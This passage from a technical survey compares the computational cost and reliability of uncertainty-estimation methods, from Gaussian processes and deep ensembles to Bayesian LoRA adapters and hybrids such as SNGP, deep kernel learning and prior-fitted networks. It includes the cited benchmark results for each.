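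| BNN, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Up to tens of thousands of full-data gradients per sample | $SW$ | $S$ passes |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | One training of two networks | Encoder and decoder | One encoder pass for the code |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One training | $W$ | $S$ passes |
| SWAG with $K$ saved deviations | One training plus some further passes through the data | $(K+2)W$ | $S$ passes |
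| Laplace, last layer with $k$ inputs | One training plus about one pass through the data | $W+k^2$ | One pass plus about $k^2$ operations |
| Deep ensemble of $M$ | $M$ trainings | $MW$ | $M$ passes |

The VAE seems to need little computation partly because the spread of its codes leaves out uncertainty about the model. Estimating an input's likelihood from 100 codes takes one encoder pass and 100 decoder passes. Using five decoders to represent the posterior raises the number of decoder passes to 500.

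### The cube of the data

An exact GP uses a matrix of covariances between every pair of training inputs. For 10,000 inputs, this matrix has 100 million entries and takes 0.8 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. For a million inputs, it takes 8 terabytes.

The usual way to solve the GP equations is to factorize this matrix, which takes about $n^3/3$ operations. At ten trillion operations a second, this would take 0.03 seconds for 10,000 points and 9 hours for a million. Fitting the lengthscales requires a new factorization for every setting, so trying 100 settings on a million points would take 39 days.

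Once the factorization is done, the mean at a new input takes about $n$ operations to compute, and the variance takes about $n^2$. With 10,000 training points, the variance therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as many operations as the mean.

*Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (Rathore, Frangella and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of direct factorization at around 10,000 points. That is conservative for the largest processors, since 100,000 points need 80 gigabytes and about half a minute per hyperparameter setting. But ten times as many points would need 100 times the memory and 1,000 times the time.

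### Ways around the full matrix

Inducing points are a small set of $m$ artificial inputs. The method represents the whole function by its values at these inputs, and training fits those values to all the data. With $n = 10^6$ examples and $m = 1{,}000$ inducing points, $nm^2$ is $10^{12}$, a million times less than $n^3$.

An inducing-point approximation loses detail finer than the spacing of the points, and the model tends to treat that detail as noise. If each input variable ranges over ten lengthscales, a grid with one inducing point per lengthscale needs 10 points for one variable, 1,000 for three and ten billion for ten. Real data rarely fill the whole input space, so fewer points may be enough.

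*SIKA-GP*, which the web page *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* summarizes, further reduces the work per example by arranging the inducing points of a one-dimensional GP in a hierarchy. With 1,025 inducing points, a typical input involves only 12 basis functions.

Vecchia's approximation keeps all the data but ignores most of the pairs. One can write the joint probability of the measurements as a product in which each measurement depends on all the earlier ones. The approximation keeps only a few neighbours $N(i)$ for each:

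$$p(y)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{n}p\big(y_i\mid y_{N(i)}\big).$$

With 30 neighbours, the method takes about $30^3n$ operations, or 27 billion for a million points. *GraphGP* (Dodge, Frank and Clark, 2026) describes it as suited to stationary kernels that decay with distance. It is less suited to a yearly cycle in daily data, because a day's 30 nearest neighbours all fall within about a month of it and contain no direct information about the same date last year.

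Iterative solvers keep the original model. They start from a guess for the solution of $(K+\sigma_n^2I)v=y$ and improve it step by step. Each step of the conjugate gradient method multiplies the matrix by a vector, which takes about $n^2$ operations. The program can recompute the matrix entries as needed instead of storing them. For a million points, a hundred steps would take about 3,300 times fewer operations than a factorization.

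However, an iterative GP is exact only if the solver has converged, and nobody knows beforehand whether a hundred steps are enough. Closely spaced points and low noise make the equations ill-conditioned, so small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution, and the solver needs many more steps. On a data set of 1.84 million household electricity readings, Rathore and colleagues obtained a test error of 1.278 with conjugate gradients and 0.027 with their own solver, which works on a block of points at a time.

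New data also enlarge the set of equations to solve. *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference* (2025) proposes starting the iterative solver from the previous solution, which should help in Bayesian optimization, where data arrive a few points at a time.

*gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2025) changes the Gaussian process kernel so that it can return exactly zero for some pairs of points, which lets a computer skip most of the covariance matrix. Training determines which pairs remain correlated. Inference is exact for that kernel, but the method saves little computation unless most pairs are in fact unrelated.

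### The largest fits so far

Pan, Abdulah and colleagues (2025), in *Scaled Block Vecchia Approximation for High-Dimensional Gaussian Process Emulation on GPUs*, report that the largest dense exact fit they know of ran on the Frontier supercomputer, partly in reduced numerical precision. They fitted a problem about a hundred times larger with a neighbour method that handles points in blocks. Greengard, Rachh and Barnett (2022), in *Equispaced Fourier representations for efficient Gaussian process regression*, replace the kernel with a sum of waves whose frequencies lie on a regular grid.

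| Approach | Data points | Hardware | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense exact GP on Frontier | 27.24 million | About 36,000 GPUs | Very few people have the hardware |
| Exact GP with a sparse kernel (Noack and colleagues) | 10 million | Distributed high-performance computing | Most pairs must be uncorrelated |
| Iterative solver (Rathore and colleagues) | 331 million | 3 GPUs | No measured quality of the error bars |
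| Fourier grid (Greengard and colleagues) | 1 billion | A desktop computer, 2 minutes | Works only with few inputs |
| Blocks of neighbours (Pan and colleagues) | 2.56 billion | Up to 512 GPUs | Ignores most distant points |

These fits are not equally useful for quantifying uncertainty. The 331 million points were New York taxi rides, and the full matrix would have taken about 440 petabytes in single precision. On smaller data sets, Rathore and colleagues computed the likelihood from 64 posterior samples, but they lacked the memory to do so here and reported only the error of the predicted durations. The result is impressive as regression, but it doesn't show that a GP can supply good error bars at that size. The sparse-kernel fit keeps the exact posterior for its kernel, although Noack and colleagues expect their method to be slower than some approximations and to need more computing power.

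### Multiples of an ordinary network

The compute needed to train a network grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so network methods differ by a constant factor. Mean-field inference doubles the number of parameters. An ensemble multiplies training compute, storage and prediction compute by the number of members, while dropout multiplies only prediction compute.

In their study of atomic energies, Farris and colleagues used five networks for the ensemble and 20 weight samples for the variational BNNs, so each BNN prediction took four times as many passes. Each BNN was trained only once, but that training could still be slow because the best step sizes were usually 10 to 200 times smaller than the ensemble's and the random weights made the gradients noisy.

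Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used to need far more computation than the other methods. A 2021 study by Izmailov and colleagues used 60 million passes through the data for its image classifier. If ordinary training takes 200 passes, the same computation would train 300,000 networks. The newer samplers that Sommer and Rügamer recommend have closed most of this gap, since they take about as long as the initial training.

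The newer samplers still need a lot of storage, and a lot of computation at prediction time. A hundred samples of a network with 22 million weights take up 8.8 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, and using all of them requires a hundred forward passes per input. Keeping fewer samples saves computation but makes the estimated uncertainty noisier.

### One evaluation against twenty

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) compared these costs on industrial problems in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*. They trained networks to replace slow simulations of airflow and car crashes. In the main test, they trained the networks on 3,252 car shapes to predict the pressure and friction at every point on a car's surface.

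| Method | Networks trained and stored | Evaluations per car |
|---|---|---|
| GP-based | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 |

The GP-based method replaces the network's output layer with GPs that use inducing points, so one evaluation gives both a mean and a variance. Training is the computationally demanding part, because it must fit the network, the kernels and the inducing points together. An ensemble's members can run in parallel, which reduces the running time but not the total computation.

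Methods that estimate uncertainty from samples also have a sampling error. If $S$ independent draws come from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the usual estimate of that variance has a standard error of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/(S-1)}$. Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the relative standard error of the estimated standard deviation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(S-1)}}.$$

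With 20 dropout passes, the relative standard error of the estimated standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{38}$, or 16%. If the true standard deviation is 10, estimates between about 8.4 and 11.6 are typical. For an ensemble of five, the error is 35%. Reducing it to 10% takes 51 draws and to 5% takes 201, so each halving needs about four times as many passes. An iterative GP that relies on 64 posterior samples likewise has an error of about 9%.

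The formula assumes independent Gaussian draws, but ensemble members may not meet that assumption. The noise also matters less for some uses than for others. In one airflow case, Tangsali and colleagues measured how well the dropout uncertainty ranked the points by their actual error. The rank correlation was 0.570 with 5 passes, 0.645 with 20 and 0.658 with 40. Going from 20 to 40 passes doubled the computation but raised the correlation by only 0.013.

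More passes cannot correct a miscalibrated spread. Before rescaling, dropout's nominal 95% intervals contained only 51% of the true values on familiar car shapes, compared with 68% for the ensemble and 90% for the GP-based method. Rescaling on 100 other cars brought all three close to 95%, which suggests that a small calibration set is a better use of resources than hundreds of passes, at least for familiar shapes.

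The single evaluation gives only a separate variance for each point on the surface, but an engineer usually wants the uncertainty of the total drag, which depends on whether the errors at different points are correlated. If 10,000 points each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 100 when the errors are independent and 10,000 when they are identical. Each ensemble member predicts a whole surface, so one can compute the drag for each member and measure the spread. Doing this changed the ensemble's estimated uncertainty by a factor of 15 to 22 compared with assuming independence. The GP-based method, as implemented, did not produce such samples.

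### When the order changes

A GP needs the least computation when there are few data. Suppose a laboratory has 100 experiments and can train either an exact GP, trying 100 hyperparameter settings, or a network with 20,000 weights, making 1,000 passes through the data. Training the network takes about six operations per weight for each example in each pass, or about 12 billion in total, while the GP needs about 33 million. The two need about the same number of operations near 1,900 experiments. At 10,000 experiments, the GP needs 28 times as many as the network.

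Whether dropout or an ensemble needs less computation depends on the number of predictions. Suppose a network trains on 10,000 examples for 100 epochs, and each training step on an example takes as much computation as three forward passes. Training it once then takes the equivalent of 3 million forward passes. An ensemble of five networks needs 12 million more than dropout for training, but 15 fewer for each prediction if dropout uses 20. The ensemble therefore needs less computation in total after 800,000 predictions. A molecular simulation can easily require that many energy predictions, but an engineer who screens a few thousand car designs would need less computation with dropout.

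Model size matters most for methods that store several copies of the network or double its parameters. The titanium dioxide networks of Farris and colleagues had 2,642 weights, so five copies fit in about 53 kilobytes. A language model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and five separately trained copies take 70 gigabytes. Training needs several times more memory than storing the weights, for gradients and other working values. At this size, even a mean-field distribution over all the weights is hard to fit in memory, and methods that treat only a small part of the network as uncertain need the least.

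### Small Bayesian additions to language models

Bayesian work on language models mostly relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large model on a small data set. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$y=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains that a Bayesian version puts a distribution over $A$, $B$ or both and averages predictions over samples from that distribution.

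*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the computational overhead of several such methods relative to ordinary LoRA. The paper's method controls LoRA's matrices $A$ and $B$ through small random matrices, much as inducing points control a GP. It added 0.42 million parameters to the adapter's 4.48 million.

| Method | Training time | Peak training memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
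| Mean-field inference, 4 samples | 4.19 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| BLoB, a newer mean-field method, 4 samples | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| Laplace, all adapted layers | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.36 |
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 2 samples | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.79 |

Doubling the adapter's parameters barely increases memory use, because the frozen model takes up nearly all of the memory. The ensemble's threefold memory use is avoidable for the same reason, since one can train the adapters one after another on a shared frozen model.

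Lin and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion weights. On a small set of common-sense questions, their method reduced the calibration error of a 7-billion-weight model from 30.8% to 4.9%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which takes almost no computation, reduced it to 12.8%. On a set of science questions, this simple correction gave a lower error than their method, 4.6% against 9.2%. The extra computation is therefore not always worthwhile if the only goal is calibration on familiar questions.

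Other methods make the uncertain part even smaller. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues use only as many random dimensions as the rank and add about 1,000 parameters in total in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025). They applied the method to a model four times as large as those in earlier Bayesian work. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) treats only the choice of active components as uncertain, so a rank of 8 needs eight on-off switches per adapted matrix.

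Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) report in *BaLoRA* that, on a materials problem, a small input-dependent distribution gave uncertainty estimates that followed the model's errors more closely than those from an ensemble of adapters. The estimates improved with more computation per prediction.

Treating only some weights as uncertain reduces training computation and storage, but each sample generally still requires a run through the billions of frozen weights. The resulting estimate also omits any uncertainty about the frozen weights. In the earlier example with two weights and nine measurements at (1, 1), freezing one weight at its trained value gives an epistemic variance of 0.10 at the untested input (1, −1), instead of the exact 2.00. An adapter's posterior similarly treats everything the model learned before fine-tuning as certain. Even the sampler that Sommer and Rügamer cite for an 8-billion-weight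 model left more than 97% of the weights fixed.

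## Models that combine the families

Joining a Gaussian process (GP) to a neural network could address these trade-offs by combining the network's learned features with the GP's uncertainty about inputs far from the data. This would remove the need to choose between the families if it introduced no new weaknesses.

### A Gaussian process on a network's features

Deep kernel learning passes each input through a network $g_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, then applies an ordinary kernel to the resulting features:

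$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x')=k\big(g_\phi(x),\,g_\phi(x')\big).$$

Two pictures of cats can then count as similar even if their pixels differ, and one pass through the network is enough to predict both a mean and a variance. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists applications from biological sequence design to predicting poverty from satellite images. One drawback is that the model is harder to interpret, because a lengthscale now describes a learned feature instead of an input such as temperature.

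Users often fit the network's weights as if they were kernel hyperparameters, by maximizing the marginal likelihood. This works well for a handful of hyperparameters. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) shows that with thousands, it can overfit more than ordinary training does. On 200 points from a curve with one input, a GP with a squared-exponential kernel gave a smooth fit, while the deep kernel gave a jagged one that swung wildly outside the data. An ordinary network with the same feature layers did better than the deep kernel, which had given almost every pair of inputs a correlation close to 1.

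Ober and colleagues explain this with a property of the marginal likelihood. If the function variance is fitted too, the data-fit term equals $-n/2$ at the optimum for every kernel, so only the complexity penalty distinguishes one kernel from another. Correlating the points reduces that penalty. Wilson and colleagues reply that the best function variance itself depends on the outputs, so the penalty contains a second data-fit term. They point out that without this term, fitting an ordinary GP would always produce a very large lengthscale, which doesn't happen.

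An example with two measurements shows that the effect of correlation on the marginal likelihood depends on the outputs. If the noise variance is 1% of the function variance, and the function variance is set to its best value, raising the correlation between the two function values from 0 to 1 increases the log marginal likelihood by 2.65 when the outputs are 1 and 1, but lowers it by 2.65 when they are 1 and −1. A lengthscale treats all pairs at the same distance alike, but a flexible network can move any two inputs together because their outputs happened to agree. In the extreme case, the network could learn each training label as its feature. The GP would then only have to fit a straight line, which is possible with all the points almost perfectly correlated.

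The tests on real data are more convincing than the algebra. Ober and colleagues trained deep kernels to estimate people's ages from photographs, starting from a pretrained network. Doubling the batch size from 100 to 200 photographs raised the lower bound on the log marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 per photograph, but the test log-likelihood fell from −4.7 to −10.4. They conclude that the random noise of small batches, rather than the marginal likelihood, usually protects deep kernels from overfitting.

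Sampling the network's weights instead of optimizing them removed the jagged fit on the small problem. On the photographs, approximate sampling raised the test log-likelihood to 0.42, but an ordinary network with sampled weights reached 0.39, so most of the improvement did not need a GP. On CIFAR-10 the GP helped more, with a log-likelihood of −1.11 against −1.89. However, sampling again requires many passes per prediction. Wilson and colleagues suggest remedies that need less computation, such as training the network first and then freezing it, or choosing the weights by how well one part of the data predicts the rest. Their reply has no new experiments, and they accept that the marginal likelihood can favour models that generalize badly.

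### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

Even without overfitting, the network may discard information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from the training data, a failure known as feature collapse. Suppose the label depends only on the first of two input variables, and the network keeps only that variable. With one measurement at (0, 0) and the settings of the earlier worked example, a GP on this feature has a variance of 0.09 at (0, 3), compared with 1.00 for a GP on the original inputs.

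The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), described by Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, makes two changes to an ordinary network. The first, spectral normalization, is meant to preserve distances between inputs in residual networks, whose layers add a correction $r(h)$ to their input $h$. It shrinks a layer's weight matrix whenever the matrix's largest stretching factor exceeds a limit $c$. If $c<1$, each layer changes the distance between two inputs by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten layers and $c=0.5$, the total factor can be anywhere from 0.001 to 58.

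The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate GP built from 1,024 random cosine functions of the features. A Laplace approximation gives each logit a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, and the classifier uses the softmax of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

A larger variance therefore lowers the confidence. Far from the training features, $m$ also shrinks towards zero.

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with ensembles of ten networks. These are their results, averaged over ten runs, for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes.

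| Measure | Ordinary network | GP layer only | SNGP | Ensemble | Ensemble of SNGPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.4% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.941 | 0.767 | 0.761 | 0.674 | 0.635 |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 0.258 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.799 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 images | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.819 |

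A single SNGP was better than the ordinary ensemble at recognizing house numbers as unfamiliar, and it was much better calibrated on corrupted images. But it was less accurate, and worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images, which are more similar to the training data. Some of the calibration gain may have little to do with distance, because Liu and colleagues tune the size of the GP's variance on held-out data, which works much like dividing the logits by a constant.

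The table also gives little support to the theory about distances, since the GP layer did almost as well without spectral normalization. The evidence is stronger for text, where a language model had to recognize requests outside the 150 services it knew. The AUROC was 0.941 with the GP layer alone, 0.969 for SNGP and 0.964 for an ensemble.

### Uncertainty in the last layer only

A Bayesian last layer is simpler still. It keeps the network's features $\varphi(x)$ and puts a Gaussian distribution with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$ over the output weights, so a numerical prediction has the variance

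$$\varphi(x)^\top S\,\varphi(x)+\sigma_n^2.$$

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train the features and this Gaussian together. For regression, their objective is the average over the data of

$$\log\mathcal N\big(y_i\mid\bar w^\top\varphi(x_i),\sigma_n^2\big)-\frac{\varphi(x_i)^\top S\,\varphi(x_i)}{2\sigma_n^2},$$

minus the divergence from the prior divided by $n$. Training needs no random draws, because the second term already accounts for the spread of the weights. With a single feature equal to 1, unit noise and a standard Gaussian prior, the best $S$ is $1/(1+n)$, the exact posterior variance from the one-weight network. The extra work per example grows only with the square of the last layer's width. For classification the bound is looser, so the fitted Gaussian is only an approximation even when the features are right. Harrison and colleagues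 report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines, at almost no extra computation.

A Bayesian last layer leaves out uncertainty about the fixed feature extractor, just as freezing a language model's weights leaves out uncertainty about those weights. Suppose a network computes the feature $h=ax_1+(1-a)x_2$ and multiplies it by an output weight $v$ with a standard normal prior. If every training input has $x_1=x_2$, the data don't constrain $a$. After 100 measurements at (1, 1) that average 1, with unit noise, the posterior for $v$ has a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 0.0099. At the untested input (1, −1), the feature is $2a-1$. If training left $a$ at 0.5, the feature is zero and so is the last layer's variance. But if every $a$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the true epistemic variance is 0.33.

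Distance-preserving features would help in this example, because they would preserve the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$. But they would not represent disagreement between several plausible feature extractors that all preserve distance. Harrison and colleagues offer a version that also places a variational distribution over the feature weights, but it needs sampling again.

### Stacking Gaussian processes

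Deep GPs put a distribution over the features by making each layer a GP. With two layers, the model is

$$f(x)=f_2\big(f_1(x)\big).$$

The function $f_1$ bends and stretches the input space, and $f_2$ is smooth in the stretched space. A deep GP can therefore represent a function that is flat in one region and steep in another, which a standard kernel with one lengthscale handles badly. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* proves that suitable deep GPs learn compositional functions at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, as Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) do.

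In return for this gain, the model loses the GP's exact formula for the posterior. If $f_1$ is known, $f_2$ has an ordinary GP posterior, but $f_1$ is unknown and enters the kernel of $f_2$ nonlinearly, so the combined posterior is not Gaussian. It also has mirror-image modes, because reversing the sign of $f_1$ and reflecting $f_2$ leaves the prediction unchanged. BNNs with tanh units have the same symmetry.

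Damianou and Lawrence proposed a variational approximation for deep GPs in 2013. In 2017 Salimbeni and Deisenroth published a method that uses inducing points in each layer and draws random values layer by layer, and they applied it to data sets of up to a billion points. In 2018 Havasi, Hernández-Lobato and Murillo-Fuentes found evidence that the posterior over the hidden layers is non-Gaussian, and they used a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of a variational approximation. Users of deep GPs, like users of BNNs, must therefore choose between sampling and a more convenient approximation.

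Depth also changes the prior in ways that are hard to predict. If $f_1$ is uncorrelated at two inputs, both layers have a variance of 1, and $f_2$ has a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, then the final outputs at those inputs have a correlation of $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. Duvenaud and co-authors showed in 2014 that very deep stacks can lose almost all their variation except along a single direction, and that feeding the original input into every layer prevents this.

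### Gaussian processes inside autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) does not normally represent uncertainty about its decoder. Neil Lawrence's GP latent variable model, from 2004, uses a GP as the decoder, with a separate function from codes to each pixel. The variance of a reconstruction then grows as its code moves away from the codes of the training images, reflecting epistemic uncertainty about the decoder. Computation grows with the cube of the number of images unless the model uses inducing points. A GP decoder with a standard kernel also lacks the built-in assumptions about images that a convolutional network has.

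Models usually called GP-VAEs keep a neural decoder and put a GP prior over the codes, so that images taken at neighbouring times or angles have similar codes. In the earlier linear VAE, the posterior variance of a code was 0.20. Observing a second frame whose code has a prior correlation of 0.9 with the first reduces that variance to 0.15. Such correlations help fill gaps in medical records or video. The models still represent uncertainty only about the codes and not about the decoder.

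### Networks with a random input

Depeweg and colleagues combined a BNN with a latent variable for each example:

$$y_i=f(x_i,z_i;w)+\varepsilon_i,\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The random input $z_i$ represents whatever varies from case to case, and the distribution over the weights $w$ represents uncertainty about the function. Since the network can transform $z_i$ in any way, the noise distribution can have two peaks or change with $x$, as in the paper's experiment with a two-branched curve. This model assigns aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to separate parts more directly than any other hybrid described here.

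In practice, changes in the weights and latent values can offset each other. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez showed that the most probable combination of the two can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose 1,000 examples come from $y=wx+bz+\varepsilon$ with $b=1$. Multiplying $b$ by 10 and dividing every $z_i$ by 10 leaves the fit unchanged. With standard Gaussian priors, the smaller latent values raise the log probability by about 495, while the larger $b$ lowers it by only 49.5, so the wrong setting is more probable. A new prediction draws $z$ from its original distribution, so the noise from $bz$ has a standard deviation ten times too large.

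Averaging over all the latent values would avoid this error, but that average has no closed form for a neural network. Variational methods can show a similar bias. Yacoby and colleagues developed a training procedure that keeps the fitted latent values consistent with their prior. Without such a safeguard, how well noise is separated from model uncertainty depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

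### Learning to do the inference

Prior-fitted networks move nearly all the computation to a time before the user's data exist. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced them in 2021. A program draws a random function from a prior, generates a small data set from it and hides one label. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, receives the rest of the data set and predicts the hidden label. Training repeats this over millions of artificial data sets and minimizes

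$$\mathbb E\big[-\log q(y_*\mid x_*,D)\big].$$

Because this is a proper scoring rule, the best output $q$ is the posterior predictive distribution under the simulator's prior. For example, if the simulator draws each coin's probability of a one from a Beta(2, 2) prior, the best prediction of another one after three ones in ten tosses is 0.357, which is also the result from Bayes' rule. At prediction time, the network's weights stay fixed. It takes the user's whole data set as input and returns an approximation of the posterior predictive distribution in a single pass.

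TabPFN applies this to tables of data. The version that Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025 handles up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to beat an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods, which had been tuned for four hours. Version 2.5, released that November, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. For small tables, these results are a serious challenge to the idea that a model must trade off accuracy, uncertainty estimation and speed.

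One limit is that the network returns only the averaged prediction, which does not separate noise from epistemic uncertainty. In the coin example, exact predictions still give the epistemic variance indirectly. Adding a hypothetical eleventh toss that lands on one raises the prediction from 0.357 to 0.400, and the variance is 0.357 × (0.400 − 0.357) = 0.015. A trained network only approximates these predictions, and small inconsistencies between them could hide a difference this small.

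The prior is also hard to inspect, because it consists of a simulator and whatever the transformer learned from it. One can't read the assumed smoothness of a function from it, as one can from a kernel. If real data differ from every simulated data set, the guarantee no longer applies. Thomas Nagler showed in 2023 that the variance of such a network shrinks as the user's data grow, but the transformer architecture doesn't ensure that its systematic error also shrinks. Standard attention also compares every row with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of rows.

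### Can one pass match an ensemble?

Networks that need only one pass most directly challenge the idea that every method involves a trade-off. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate methods as low, medium or high, with "high" meaning comparable to deep ensembles on standard tests.

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | High | High |
| DUQ, DUE and DDU | High | Medium–high |
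| SNGP | Medium–high | Medium–high |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Medium | Medium |
| Variational BNN | Medium | Medium |
| Laplace, last layer | Low | Medium |

The second row covers three methods. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures the distance from an input's features to the centre of each class. Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) uses a deep kernel with inducing points and spectral normalization. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalization, then fits one Gaussian per class to its features. A low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty.

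The survey bases this row's rating mainly on the paper that proposed DDU. An earlier version of that paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 over 25 runs. DDU distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.977 for an ensemble of five. On CIFAR-100 images, DDU scored 0.913 and the ensemble 0.921. These results justify a high rating for DDU, but the single rating for all three methods hides DUQ's weaker scores of 0.937 and 0.859, which were below the 0.944 and 0.894 of an ordinary softmax.

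Other researchers' tests are less favourable to DDU. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) asked whether uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions when images change, using corrupted photographs and simulated driving scenes with fading light and increasing rain. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Driving scenes |
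|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than guessing on the driving scenes. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat the softmax, but SNGP was very slightly behind it on these scenes.

The test is partly unfair to DDU because it used only the feature density. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be common in the training data and still easy to misread, and DDU relies on its softmax entropy for such cases. But *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested the detection of unfamiliar images, which is what the feature density is for. It compared 18 methods on distinguishing ordinary ImageNet photographs from moderately corrupted ones, and DDU came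 last, with an AUROC of 0.675. The best method had been tuned on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its lead disappeared when the corruption became stronger. A method's rank on one kind of unfamiliar image is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another.

Mucsányi and colleagues also checked whether the usual entropy formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It did not separate them well in any of the twelve methods to which it applied, including SNGP, which adds a GP layer. The two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 in every method, while the researchers put the unavoidable correlation in this data set at no more than 0.45.

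Architecture also matters. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, DDU separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing with a spectrally normalized residual network. With VGG-16 and LeNet, two older architectures that lack residual connections, the feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped. Postels and colleagues found that stronger feature regularization, which is meant to preserve distance, did not reliably improve uncertainty estimates in SNGP, DUQ or DDU.

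All these single-pass methods also use one set of features, so they miss the disagreement between different solutions that an ensemble can show. The results for SNGP suggest that capturing this disagreement helps. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of ten SNGPs had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.099 for one SNGP and 0.092 for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. The SNGP ensemble also had the best likelihood in each of Liu and colleagues' image tests. But it requires training and running ten networks, and on ordinary ImageNet photographs its calibration error was 0.039, three times that of a single SNGP.
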